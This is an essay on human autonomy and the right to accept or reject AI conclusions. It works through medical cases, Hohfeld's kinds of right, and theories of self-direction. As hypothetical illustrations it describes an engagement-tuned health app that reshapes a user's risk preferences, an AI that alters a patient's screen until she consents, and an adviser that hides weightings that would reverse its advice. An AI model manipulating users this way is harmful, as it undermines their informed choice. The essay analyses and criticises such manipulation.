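# Human autonomy in joint human-AI decision-making: the right to accept or reject an AI's conclusions

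## What is a joint human-AI decision, and what would a right to reject consist of?

In a joint human-AI decision, an AI system contributes a conclusion, such as a finding, score, prediction or recommendation, and a person contributes a judgement or an approval. Doctors, judges and loan officers all make decisions of this sort. Human autonomy means governing one's choices by one's own values and reasons, so a person who takes part in a decision but cannot in practice reject the AI's conclusion may have little autonomy in it. The debate is about whether people have a right to accept or reject an AI system's conclusions, and what such a right would have to contain.

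Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read chest scans. The system marks a nodule in a patient's lung as cancerous and recommends surgery. The surgeon must decide, in a professional role, whether to offer the operation. The patient must decide for himself whether to have it, and he is also the affected person, the one the decision is about. In a courtroom, the decision-maker and the affected person are usually different people, since the judge decides and the defendant lives with the result.

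The system's conclusion has two parts. "This is cancer" is a claim about tissue that a pathologist could eventually confirm or refute. "Operate" rests on that claim and on a view, which no biopsy can settle, of how to weigh a longer life against the risks of surgery and a hard recovery.

In medicine, a joint human-AI decision is shared decision-making between clinicians and patients, with an AI system as a third contributor. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) uses a standard definition of shared decision-making, in which clinicians and patients share the best available evidence and patients get support in forming informed preferences. *Rethinking Health Agents* (2026), a paper on how AI might join care teams, starts from the expectation that licensed clinicians and patients keep the final say. What this requires depends on how the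 hospital has set up the AI system.

### Four forms of joint decision

In the most familiar arrangement, the AI advises and the person decides. For example, a surgeon sees the system's report beside a scan, and nothing happens until the surgeon acts. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* argues that values built into a merely assistive system pose a negligible threat to the patient's autonomy, so long as the clinician knows what those values are and engages responsibly with the patient. The clinician's knowledge matters because a surgeon cannot correct for a value judgement they are unaware of, such as a decision by the developers to miss as few cancers as possible even if that means more false alarms.

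A hospital could instead let the conclusion stand unless someone intervenes. The system books the operating theatre and the surgeon has two days to cancel, so her silence counts as acceptance. *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (Parks, 2025) recounts a fatal case from another field. In March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and had reclassified her several times. It was designed to leave emergency braking to the safety driver, who was free to brake throughout but was not paying adequate attention.

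The AI may also narrow the options. Suppose the surgeon's screen offers two operations but omits the option of waiting three months and scanning again. She and the patient can choose freely between the operations, but neither sees that the AI has ruled out waiting, so they don't know there is a conclusion to reject. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2023) identifies a further risk: algorithms that pre-select options can encourage people's tendency to adapt their preferences to the options in front of them.

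Finally, an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over several steps by itself, may ask for approval before acting. For example, it drafts the referral, chooses the tests and prepares the theatre booking, then waits for the surgeon's approval. If she doesn't respond, nothing happens, which is safer than booking by default. But the agent has already made many smaller choices that she may never have looked at.

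*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), a set of principles and policy recommendations for AI in Europe, distinguishes people "in the loop", who are part of the process, from people "on the loop", who at least control it. A surgeon who receives advice is in the loop, and one who has two days to cancel is on the loop. The distinction fits a surgeon choosing from a narrowed list less well, because she makes the choice but has no part in narrowing the list.

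### Three things a person might reject

"Rejecting the AI's conclusion" can mean disbelieving it, declining to act on it, or refusing to have an AI system involved at all. A person can easily do one of these without the others, but people conflate them.

The patient may accept the finding that the nodule is cancer but reject the recommendation of surgery, because he is eighty-four and would rather spend the spring at home than in hospital. The surgeon may think the system has probably mistaken an old scar for a tumour, but still give its finding some weight and offer a biopsy, because the patient could be seriously harmed if she is wrong.

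Refusing AI involvement is different again, because a person can do it without having a view about any conclusion. Before there is a result to dispute, a patient can ask that no AI system read his scan, perhaps because he objects to the use of his data. Refusal achieves less once the surgeon has seen the word "cancerous" on the screen, because she will still know what the system concluded. Whether patients have any valid claim to refuse in this way is a separate dispute.

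Disbelief differs from the other things a right to reject might protect, because no hospital can order a surgeon to be convinced. A hospital can control whether she may say that she is unconvinced, write it in the notes and act on it, and whether she sees enough information to form a view. A right to reject therefore has to be mostly about action and the conditions for judging.

### Hohfeld's four kinds of right

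The word "right" is as ambiguous as "reject". In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used "right" for four different relations and switched between them mid-argument. His analysis is still the usual starting point. The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), but use "liberty" where Hohfeld preferred "privilege".

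| Kind of right | A has it when | Where that leaves B |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | A has no duty not to do the thing | B has no claim that A refrain |
| Claim | B owes A a duty to do, or not do, the thing | B has that duty |
| Power | A can change A's own or B's rights and duties | B's position is open to change by A |
| Immunity | B cannot change A's rights and duties | B lacks the power |

The surgeon has a **liberty to disregard** the system if no rule obliges her to follow it. Strictly, discretion requires two liberties, one to follow and one not to follow. Hospital protocol can take one of these away from the surgeon, but not from the patient, who has no duty to follow a treatment recommendation.

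A liberty to do something, however, does not by itself oblige others to let you do it. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but they don't promise not to interfere. He wrongs nobody if he eats it, and they don't wrong him if they hold the dish so tightly that he can't. Hohfeld called it a non sequitur when the English judge Lord Lindley moved from "he was at liberty to do it" to "others had a duty not to prevent him". Whether others should have that duty is, he wrote, a question of justice and policy. Suppose a hospital's policy leaves surgeons free to disregard the AI, but each time they do, they must fill in a twelve-field form and call the department head. The surgeons still have the liberty, but a policy that only affirms it does not help them use it.

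**A power to decide.** Consent is a standard example of a power. The patient has a claim that nobody cut into him, and by consenting he waives it, which makes permissible an operation that would otherwise wrong him. If he refuses, the claim remains. Neither the AI's conclusion nor the surgeon's agreement with it can waive the claim for him. His consent lifts the surgeon's duty not to operate, but it does not create a duty to operate. If the AI recommends surgery and the patient wants it, but the surgeon thinks it a mistake, his acceptance of the conclusion does not bind her.

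The surgeon's power is over the treatment plan. When she cancels the booking, the theatre staff no longer have a duty to prepare for the operation. Hohfeld notes that a landowner who has contracted not to sell to a certain buyer still has the power to sell to him, but not the liberty. Similarly, a surgeon may have the power to overrule the system, because her cancellation takes effect, even though hospital rules forbid her to cancel. Conversely, she may be free to record her dissent while a committee or a default setting determines what happens.

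A right to reject an AI's conclusion would include **a claim to the means of judging it**. The surgeon would need the scan itself, the system's error rates on patients like this one, and enough time to look. The patient would need someone to tell him in plain words what the system found, how sure anyone is, and what happens if he waits. Unlike a liberty, a claim requires someone else to have a duty to fulfil it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a long-running worry that, outside an institution, no specific person or body has the duty to fulfil rights to goods and services. In a hospital, the vendor could owe the error rates, the hospital could owe the time, and the surgeon could owe the patient the explanation. Until someone assigns those duties, "clinicians should be able to evaluate the output" expresses a hope rather than a claim.

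A right to reject an AI's conclusion would include an immunity from penalty. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, describes how a recommendation can take away some of a clinician's authority and leave her with all of the responsibility if overruling it raises her chance of liability for an error. An immunity in Hohfeld's sense would make it void for the hospital to dismiss her for overruling, whereas under a mere duty not to dismiss her, the dismissal would take effect and she would have a grievance. The patient needs a similar protection, for instance that he cannot lose his place in follow-up care by declining the operation. The surgeon's immunity could sensibly cover only the overruling itself, and not a failure to look at the scan first.

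### Whose autonomy is the surgeon's authority?

The surgeon holds her authority to overrule the AI as part of her office, so it is misleading to call it her autonomy, though clinicians do speak of professional autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses rights of this kind. A judge, for example, has the power to send someone to prison for life, but no interest of the judge's own could justify giving her that power. The philosopher Joseph Raz similarly grounds a journalist's right to protect sources in the public's interest in independent media.

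The surgeon belongs with these two. She has power over the treatment plan because, the hospital supposes, patients do better when someone competent decides whether to act on a machine's output. This shows in the reasons she may act on. The patient can turn down surgery simply because he dislikes hospitals, but a surgeon who overruled the system because she dislikes computers would be abusing her position. She also has to explain her decision to others, which the patient does not.

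Compelling a surgeon to perform an operation she believes harmful would wrong her personally, so her conscience supports a liberty not to take part. But she could exercise that liberty by stepping aside and letting a colleague decide, so it does not support a power to settle the patient's treatment against the AI's conclusion.

If the surgeon holds her authority to overrule the AI for the patient's sake, then evidence that patients fare worse when surgeons overrule it counts directly against that authority, but not obviously against the patient's power to refuse. Her authority can even reduce his autonomy. If she privately dismisses the AI's finding and never mentions it, he loses the chance to decide about an operation he might have wanted.

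### How the question entered AI ethics

In *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework* (2018), Cowls and Floridi compared five sets of AI principles and found that they closely matched the four customary principles of bioethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. In bioethics, autonomy means individuals' right to decide which treatment they receive. Patients typically lose it involuntarily, through incapacity, but Cowls and Floridi observed that people willingly hand over some of their decision-making power to AI.

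Later that year, Floridi and colleagues named the resulting principle "meta-autonomy", or a "decide-to-delegate" model, in *AI4People*, and Floridi and Cowls (2019) restated it in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. People should keep the power to decide which decisions to take themselves, and may cede a decision when an overriding reason, such as efficacy, outweighs the loss of control. Any delegation should remain overridable in principle. Their example is a pilot who can switch off the autopilot and take back control of the aircraft. They add that choosing who should decide has to draw on knowledge of how the AI would act in the person's place, which is close to the claim to the means of judging.

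In Hohfeld's terms this is a power over powers, and it gives a weaker right to reject than it seems to. A pilot who can disengage the autopilot may have no say over individual steering corrections while it is engaged. Likewise, a hospital could make the system's readings binding on its surgeons and still satisfy the model, as long as someone chose the arrangement and can undo it. If that someone is the hospital board, humans have kept the power to decide, but neither the surgeon nor the patient has any of it. Floridi and Cowls recognize part of this problem when they note that the capacity to delegate is unequally distributed. They ask whether "we" are the patient receiving the treatment of AI or the doctor prescribing it, and answer that it depends on who "we" are.

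Later guidelines did not settle on this meaning. Prunkl compared several and found that some, including the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, never define autonomy. Others define its protection in ways that barely overlap. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group takes it to mean no "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation", while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development refers to a "capacity for human determination". A European statement on autonomous systems stresses control over such systems and knowledge about them, and Floridi and Cowls stress decision-making power. These definitions lead to different policies. For example, rules against manipulating voters online do not give the passenger of a driverless car authority over the car.

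According to Prunkl, autonomy has at least two dimensions, authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that a person's beliefs, values and reasons be their own and free of manipulative or distorting influence. Agency requires that the person can act on them and has meaningful options. A right to reject an AI's conclusion belongs mainly to agency, so a hospital could fully honour it and still fail on authenticity. For example, the surgeon can press a cancel button and the patient can refuse to sign the consent form, but the display shows the word "cancerous" in red and omits that the system is wrong about one in five such nodules. Whether their agreement would really be their own depends on what makes a reason one's own, and philosophical theories of autonomy disagree about that.

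## What do accounts of self-direction say about accepting and rejecting?

Agreement is harder to interpret than refusal. A patient who rejects an AI system's recommendation has usually made up her own mind. One who accepts it may have thought it through, but she may also have come to want whatever the system recommends, or have had no choice. Philosophers disagree about which of these patients governs herself, and therefore about whether the power to reject is part of autonomy.

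Suppose the hospital's AI system recommends surgery for a lung nodule to three women, Diane, Mona and Tess. All three agree and have the operation.

Diane spent a week reading about the system's error rates, concluded that it judges scans better than she or her surgeon could, and decided to follow its recommendations about her health from then on. She can drop this policy whenever she likes.

Mona wants the operation because an app has changed what she wants. For two years she has used a health app built on the same system, which its developers tuned to hold users' attention. Stories about cancers that doctors found too late held Mona's attention. She used to care most about staying active and would have taken some risks for it, but now she wants every risk removed. She doesn't know that the app influenced her.

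Tess talks it over with her husband and chooses surgery because she knows she would spend the months before another scan worrying. Neither of them knows that the hospital treats any refusal of an AI-recommended operation as proof that the patient is unfit to decide. If Tess had said no, the surgeon would have operated anyway.

### Endorsing one's own desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. A person has a "second-order volition" when she wants a particular desire to move her to act. An addict who takes a drug while wishing that his craving did not move him can meaningfully say that he is moved by "a force other than his own" (Frankfurt, quoted in Rostbøll).

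Gerald Dworkin gave a similar account of autonomy in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). He argued that an autonomous person can reflect critically on her first-order desires and accept them, or try to change them, in light of her higher-order values. He also required procedural independence, which rules out reflection produced by manipulation.

Diane passes both tests. She has examined her wish to follow the system and endorses it, and neither philosopher requires people to reach every decision independently of others.

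Mona also passes Frankfurt's test, because the app changed her higher-order desires as well, and she now approves of her own caution. If it had left her wanting surgery while wishing that she were less afraid, she would resemble the unwilling addict. The test therefore has the uncomfortable result that more thorough manipulation makes a person more likely to pass. Dworkin can avoid this result, because the app interfered with the reflection by which Mona came to endorse her desire.

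Tess acts on a desire that she endorses, so her choice is her own. The closest parallel in Frankfurt's work is the willing addict. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, this addict would do whatever was necessary to regain his craving if he lost it. But Tess lacks what Frankfurt called freedom of action, which he valued, because she would still have had the operation if she had wanted to refuse and tried to.

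A standard objection to accounts of this kind is that a second-order desire is just another desire. If Mona's wish for surgery needs a higher-order wish to make it hers, that higher-order wish seems to need another, and so on. Frankfurt replies, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the identification "resounds" through all the higher levels. This stops the regress but does little to show that Mona's wish is her own, since two years of alarming stories could produce a decisive commitment as easily as they produced the desire.

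The higher-order desire may also not deserve its authority. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, point out that Marilyn Friedman and Catriona Mackenzie allow that a person's first-order desires may sometimes be more authentic than her reflective ones. Suppose Mona feels reluctant on the morning of the operation and talks herself out of that feeling. Frankfurt would side with her considered view, but the reluctance may be all that remains of what she cared about before she used the app.

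### The history of a desire

John Christman's account in *The Politics of Persons* (2009) focuses on how a desire arose. To be autonomous, a person must be competent to reflect, and she must not feel alienated from the desire when she considers how she came to have it. This reflection can be hypothetical, but nothing may distort it.

Diane came to trust the system after a week of reading, and she would probably not disown that trust if she remembered how it formed. Mona's case depends on how she would react to seeing two years of the app's records. If she felt that the company had caused her fear, her desire for surgery would not be autonomous. But she might not mind, since many people get their attitude to risk from an anxious parent, and the app may only have influenced her in the same way. Christman would then need to know whether the app had damaged her ability to reflect, for instance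 by filtering out the patients who waited and did well. Tess passes Christman's test because her desire has an ordinary history and the hospital's policy had no part in it.

There is some evidence that recommendations alter preferences. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) found that an algorithm's recommendations significantly influenced how highly people rated videos. Rating a video is very different from deciding how much risk of death to live with, so the result suggests that Mona's case is possible but doesn't show that it is likely.

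The weak point in Christman's account is the word "distort". Upbringing shapes everyone's capacity to reflect, so he has to say which influences distort it. He can't define them as the ones that undermine autonomy, because he uses distortion to explain what autonomy is. The best reply is to define distortion by its effect on a person's ability to reconsider, regardless of what she decides. An influence that leaves Mona unable to take the case for waiting seriously would then distort her reflection even if surgery is the right choice. A frank talk with her surgeon might frighten her just as much, but it wouldn't distort her reflection if she could still take that case seriously.

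### Why Tess divides the accounts

Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman all consider Tess's choice her own, even though she had no alternative. The background to this view is a dispute about moral responsibility. Until about 1970, most philosophers assumed that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) links this principle to everyday excuses such as "I had no choice". Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) argued that the principle is false.

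In Frankfurt's best-known example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will intervene with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Frankfurt suggests that Black might predict Jones's choice from a twitch that has always appeared in Jones's face before one choice and never before the other. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

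Jones could not have done otherwise, but it would be strange to excuse him for that reason, because Black's readiness to intervene had no effect on what Jones did. Frankfurt argues that coercion excuses people when they act *because of* it, and that their lack of alternatives is irrelevant.

Many philosophers think the example fails. Defenders of the principle reply that Jones still had a "flicker" of an alternative, since he could have shown the sign that would trigger Black. According to *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, Frankfurt answers that such a sign is at most a precursor of a decision, with no moral significance of its own. In *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, Alvarez makes a more basic objection. The example needs a mechanism that could cause someone to perform an action he cannot avoid performing, and she argues that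 this is inconsistent with what it is to act.

Tess's case shows why Alvarez's point matters. If Tess had refused, the surgeon would still have operated, but without her consent. Because she could have withheld consent, she is responsible for giving it even by the principle that Frankfurt rejects. A closer parallel to Black would be an AI system that noticed her hesitating and kept changing what her screen showed until she agreed.

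Even if Frankfurt is right about responsibility, it doesn't follow that patients can do without the power to refuse. Frankfurt could ignore Black's plan because it made no difference to what Jones did. But the power to refuse also makes no difference to what a patient does except when she wants to refuse, which is when she needs it. So if we consider only what moved people to act, we can never detect that the power is missing in those who agree. Philosophers disagree about Tess because some are explaining what makes a choice hers, and others are explaining what control she has over her life.

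The hospital also cannot settle the matter by asking Tess whether she felt free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a smoker who feels able to resist a cigarette, decides to smoke anyway, and in fact could not have resisted. It also notes that the ability to do otherwise comes in degrees, and that any point at which pressure is said to remove it would be arbitrary. Most hospitals would let patients refuse but make them lose something by it. A patient who would lose her place in follow-up care by refusing is somewhere between Tess and a patient who can refuse freely.

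### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer accepted much of Frankfurt's argument. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982) he maintained that responsibility need not require control, even if determinism rules responsibility out. In a 1998 book with the same main title, he and Mark Ravizza distinguished regulative control, the ability to choose between alternatives, from guidance control, which a person has when she acts from a decision process that is her own and responds to reasons. They hold that responsibility requires only guidance control. Their example is a learner driver who steers to the right in a car with dual controls. She has guidance control of the car, even though her instructor would have turned it to the right if she hadn't.

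To test for it, one keeps the process that actually led to the action the same and changes the reasons. Tess passes because her way of thinking would have led her to refuse if a second scan had shown that the nodule was shrinking, and the hospital's policy is not part of that way of thinking.

Diane is a harder case for this account than for the earlier ones. Suppose a clerk has mixed up two files and the system recommends removing her healthy kidney. Her deference responds to reasons if she would notice the mistake and object. If she would still follow the recommendation, her deference responds only to the system's output, and her responsibility has to rest on her earlier decision to adopt the policy. Mona would probably respond to news that the nodule was harmless, so her process is responsive enough. But it may not be her own, because Fischer and Ravizza require a person to have taken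 responsibility for the process, and Mona knows nothing about a large part of hers.

Critics object that the verdict depends on how one describes the process. Diane's process fails if it is described as "doing what the system recommends" but passes if it is described as "deciding whom to trust on medical matters". Fischer and Ravizza have no general theory of which description is right and rely on intuitive judgements about cases. That may be good enough when a hypnotist is involved, but it is a weakness when applied to AI, because Diane's kind of deference is what we most need the account to classify. It is also an account of responsibility, and a person might be fully responsible for a choice even if she has very little say over her life.

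### Adequate options

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz gives three conditions for an autonomous life: the mental abilities needed to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. In one of his examples, a wild beast hunts a woman. The philosopher Natalie Stoljar explains that the woman has options, some of them non-trivial, but they are inadequate because the need to protect herself consumes her. Stoljar adds that a woman whose only feasible life plans are to be a nun or a wife also lacks an adequate range of options.

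Diane meets Raz's conditions because she has the abilities, nobody manipulated her, and every option remains open to her. Mona fails the independence condition. Whether Diane has good reason to defer depends on Raz's separate theory of authority, which comes up later in connection with AI systems that judge better than people do.

How Raz's account applies to Tess is less clear, because he was describing whole lives rather than single choices. She had no option but surgery, so she did not control whether it took place. Lacking one option need not stop a life from being autonomous, but this option concerns her own body, and a hospital that denies her that will probably deny her others. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, draw on Raz to argue that autonomy requires a sufficient range of options, and that adding more beyond that does nothing for it.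 On this view, a hospital need not offer Tess every conceivable treatment, but offering only one is not enough.

A follower of Frankfurt would object that Tess lost nothing she wanted. Raz can answer that an autonomous person is partly the author of her life, and Tess's life would have gone the same way in this respect whatever she decided. This reply will persuade only those who already think that being the author of one's life takes more than being content with it.

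### Relations with other people

Early feminist writers distrusted the idea of autonomy because it seemed to praise people who needed nobody, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. Later feminists reworked it as "relational autonomy", a label that covers several views. On substantive accounts, autonomous preferences must have certain contents, so a wish to be someone's servant might not qualify. On socially constitutive accounts, a person's social conditions are part of her autonomy rather than merely a help to it.

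Marina Oshana's account is socially constitutive. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, retells Oshana's example of two women who come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process. One lives in a society that gives her no way out, and Oshana considers her less autonomous than the other, although their minds are alike. Oshana would likewise count Tess as less autonomous than a patient who thinks exactly as she does but is in a hospital that respects refusals.

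Mackenzie separates three dimensions of autonomy. Self-governance is the capacity to form and act on one's own values, self-determination covers a person's freedoms and opportunities, and self-authorisation means regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life. Tess has self-governance but lacks self-determination in this decision. Mona's problem is with self-governance. For Diane, much depends on why she defers. If she judged that the system reads scans more accurately, she has used her authority over her own life. If she defers because she thinks someone like her has no business deciding, she lacks self-authorisation, even if she behaves the same way.

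*Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* explains what Tess lacks in terms close to Hohfeld's. In one sense, autonomy requires authority over one's own choices. That authority includes powers, such as consent, that depend partly on other people's recognition. The hospital would have treated Tess's "no" as a symptom instead of recognising it as a refusal.

Khader thinks that accounts like Oshana's weaken the case against paternalism. People usually argue against paternalism by appealing to autonomy, so if oppressed people have less autonomy because of their circumstances, they have less protection against those who want to decide for them. Worse, if opportunities are part of autonomy, forcing opportunities on people can count as increasing their autonomy. If Khader is right, the hospital could take away Tess's power to refuse and then cite that loss as evidence that it need not respect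 her autonomy.

In defense of multidimensional accounts, Stoljar replies that women need the freedom to act against oppressive norms, but that no one has to compel them to use it. Mackenzie argues that separating the dimensions lets reformers supply the missing one without overriding the others. Khader answers that these replies are ad hoc unless defenders explain why self-governance should outweigh opportunity, and that if it does, self-governance looks like the true core of autonomy. She would rather say that people without options lack opportunities rather than autonomy. *How Progressive Are Multidimensional Accounts of Autonomy* defends an amended version of the accounts Khader rejects.

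The replies work better for Tess than for Mona. Restoring Tess's power to refuse imposes nothing on her, because she can keep agreeing. But someone who concludes that Mona's wishes are not her own may be tempted to cancel her operation for the sake of her autonomy, which is the kind of paternalism Khader fears.

### Freedom from other people's power

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) is about freedom rather than autonomy. Pettit holds that a person is unfree when someone else can interfere in her choices arbitrarily, that is, without having to take her interests into account. The slave of a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes.

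On Pettit's account, Tess is the clearest case of someone who is unfree, because the hospital could have overridden her at will, even though it never interfered. Mona is also unfree, because the company had unchecked power over what she saw and used it to influence her choices. Diane is free as long as she can stop deferring and nobody can secretly alter the system's recommendations for their own purposes. Her week of reading would not have told her whether anyone could. If the vendor could tilt the system towards expensive operations without anyone checking, she would be under the vendor's power, however carefully she had decided to trust the system.

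Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away almost none of it. Pettit replies that the slave still depends on the master's goodwill and has reason to flatter him to keep it. In Tess's case the two sides need not disagree, because the hospital would certainly have overridden her if she had refused.

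### Two applications to AI

Prunkl's distinction between authenticity and agency, introduced in the previous section, shows how Mona's case differs from Tess's. Mona fails on authenticity because her reasons partly come from a distorting influence. Tess fails on agency because she cannot put a refusal into effect. They need different remedies. Limits on manipulative design might have protected Mona but would do nothing for Tess, who might instead be helped by an enforceable right to refuse, which would do nothing for Mona.

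The main issue in Diane's case is delegation, which Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI*, compares with asking a friend to do the shopping. Sarah is busy, so she tells John to buy whatever he likes. She hasn't given up her autonomy, because nobody forced her to ask him or to eat what he bought. According to Prunkl, people who hand tasks to AI systems also keep their autonomy if the delegation is voluntary and informed. She adds that Sarah may have had no time to shop and so no real choice. Since everyone depends on other people and on technology, Prunkl concludes that dependence does not in itself threaten autonomy, and that what matters is whether it is legitimate and morally defensible.

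The comparison is weaker for surgery than for groceries because Diane can't return to her earlier condition after an operation, whereas Sarah can simply leave John's cabbage in the fridge. Diane's continuing power to refuse matters most just before the surgeon begins.

Laitinen and Sahlgren offer a broader model. Full autonomy, on their view, includes:

- the capacity for self-determination;
- the duties that this capacity places on others;
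- respect from other people;
- self-respect;
- the actual exercise of the capacity.

These accounts treat material, economic, legal, cultural and informational resources as social and technical bases of autonomy, which are necessary for autonomy but not part of it. For example, Diane could not have made an informed decision to defer if the vendor had kept the error rates secret.

The model gives an awkward result in Diane's case. Laitinen and Sahlgren list "cognitive heteronomy" among the threats to autonomy and define it as willingly deferring to another instead of forming one's own judgement, which seems to describe her. They also say that the decision to delegate can itself be autonomous if it is deliberate and free of coercion and manipulation. The two claims are consistent if Diane's judgement about whom to trust counts as forming her own judgement. They warn that even autonomous delegation,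 if it becomes habitual, might weaken the capacity to decide. Whether it does is an empirical question about loss of skill.

Mona fails because they require a choice with no history of manipulation. Tess lacks respect from others. The hospital's policy is an example of what they call direct misrecognition, a failure to regard someone as capable of self-determination or as having a right to it.

Laitinen and Sahlgren also answer Khader's worry. They base the duty of respect on a person's capacities and potential, not on how autonomous her life currently is. Otherwise, they point out, nobody could object on grounds of autonomy to discrimination that had kept people from becoming autonomous. Tess kept her capacity to decide throughout, so the hospital cannot excuse itself by citing its own policy.

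On this account, an AI system cannot owe Tess respect because it is not a moral agent. It ought not to obstruct people's autonomy, but only in the sense that a clock ought to show the time. The corresponding duties fall on the people who design, sell, use, maintain and regulate the system.

### The verdicts

The table shows whether the patient's choice is autonomous under each account. The entry for Fischer and Ravizza is about responsibility instead, and the entry for Pettit is about freedom.

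| Account | Diane, who chose to defer | Mona, whose wants the app changed | Tess, who could not refuse | Power to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes | Yes, if she endorses her desire | Yes | Not needed |
| Dworkin | Yes | No | Yes | Safeguard |
| Christman | Yes | No, if she would disown the desire or cannot reflect properly | Yes | Safeguard |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Yes, if she would notice strong reasons to stop | Doubtful | Yes | Not needed |
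| Raz | Yes | No | No, for this choice | Part |
| Oshana | Yes, while she can stop deferring | No | No | Part |
| Mackenzie | Yes, if she sees herself as entitled to decide | No | In part | Part |
| Pettit | Yes, if nobody has unchecked power over the system | No | No | Part |
| Prunkl | Yes, if informed and voluntary | No | No | Part |
| Laitinen and Sahlgren | Yes, if deliberate | No | No | Part |

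For Raz, Oshana, Mackenzie, Prunkl, and Laitinen and Sahlgren, the power to reject is part of autonomy, at least in decisions as important as surgery. Pettit makes it part of freedom. Dworkin and Christman can treat it as a safeguard. On their accounts, a patient can be autonomous without it, but knowing that she can refuse gives her more reason to reflect before agreeing. If she then finds that a desire is not really hers, she can act on that. Frankfurt doesn't need the power to reject to explain what makes a choice a person's own, and Fischer and Ravizza don't need it to explain responsibility.

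The power to reject would not be enough to help Mona on any of these accounts, because she already has it and doesn't want to use it. She would first have to learn what the app had been showing her and what it had left out, and then have time to reconsider how much risk she is willing to live with.

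## Is a final yes or no enough for ethical and personal choices?

Mona could have refused surgery at any time, but this didn't help her because her health app had changed what she wanted. A similar problem arises in the debate about AI moral advisers, systems that would help people work out what they ought to do. A few writers think people should simply obey such a system. Most say users must be free to reject its advice, but they disagree about whether that freedom is enough.

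### Advice from the user's own values

In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed an AI adviser tailored to its user. The user picks values from a list and ranks them, and the system recommends whatever fits the ranking. They claim this would increase the user's autonomy by helping them overcome psychological limitations.

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes an AI adviser that would help people act on their own moral principles. In one everyday failure it describes, someone who cares about the environment throws a cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of. The paper models the adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer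 judges from no particular person's point of view, whereas the adviser tells users what they ought to do given their principles. Users without a worked-out moral theory could answer questions about cases, from which the system would infer their principles, or choose a ready-made version, such as one set up by Catholic experts. A few built-in limits would stop it from recommending killing or stealing. The user decides whether to take the advice.

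Suppose Ruth has to decide whether to move her father, Leon, into a care home. He is eighty-one, has fallen twice since Christmas and wants to stay in his own house. Ruth looks after him before and after work, and her marriage is suffering. She ranks Leon's safety first, his wishes second and her own family life third. The system might turn her ranking into weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, score each option out of ten, and add up the weighted scores, though neither proposal depends on this arithmetic.

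| Option | Safety | Leon's wishes | Family life | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | 9 | 2 | 8 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Live-in carer | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

The system recommends the care home, and Ruth can say yes or no. She doesn't see the last column, so she doesn't know that giving Leon's wishes the same weight as his safety would have reversed the recommendation.

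Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, make two objections to designs of this kind. The first is that the user is too passive. Once Ruth has entered her values, she can only accept or reject the result, and she can do either without understanding how her values led to it. If the machine broke down, she might decide no better than before she had it. The second is that the system works from her values without encouraging her to question them. She could change the ranking whenever she liked, but Lara and Deckers doubt that people would, especially if they thought their decision rested on a reliable machine's advice. They note that Savulescu and Maslen admit that using the machine might encourage deference over deeper reflection.

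Giubilini and Savulescu answer the second objection by arguing that their adviser would sometimes give advice the user finds hard to accept, which would make her think again. For example, it might tell a committed utilitarian to give away half his income. He could decide that he has been too selfish, settle on giving a third, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, adds that part of understanding a value is knowing what it requires in practice, so a user may come to understand her values better by seeing the recommendations that follow from them.

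This answer depends on the advice being unwelcome. If the words "care home" horrify Ruth, she will go back and look at her ranking. But if she is exhausted and half hoping for permission, the same words will relieve her and she will look no further. She most needs to examine her values when the advice suits her, but the system then gives her the least reason to do so.

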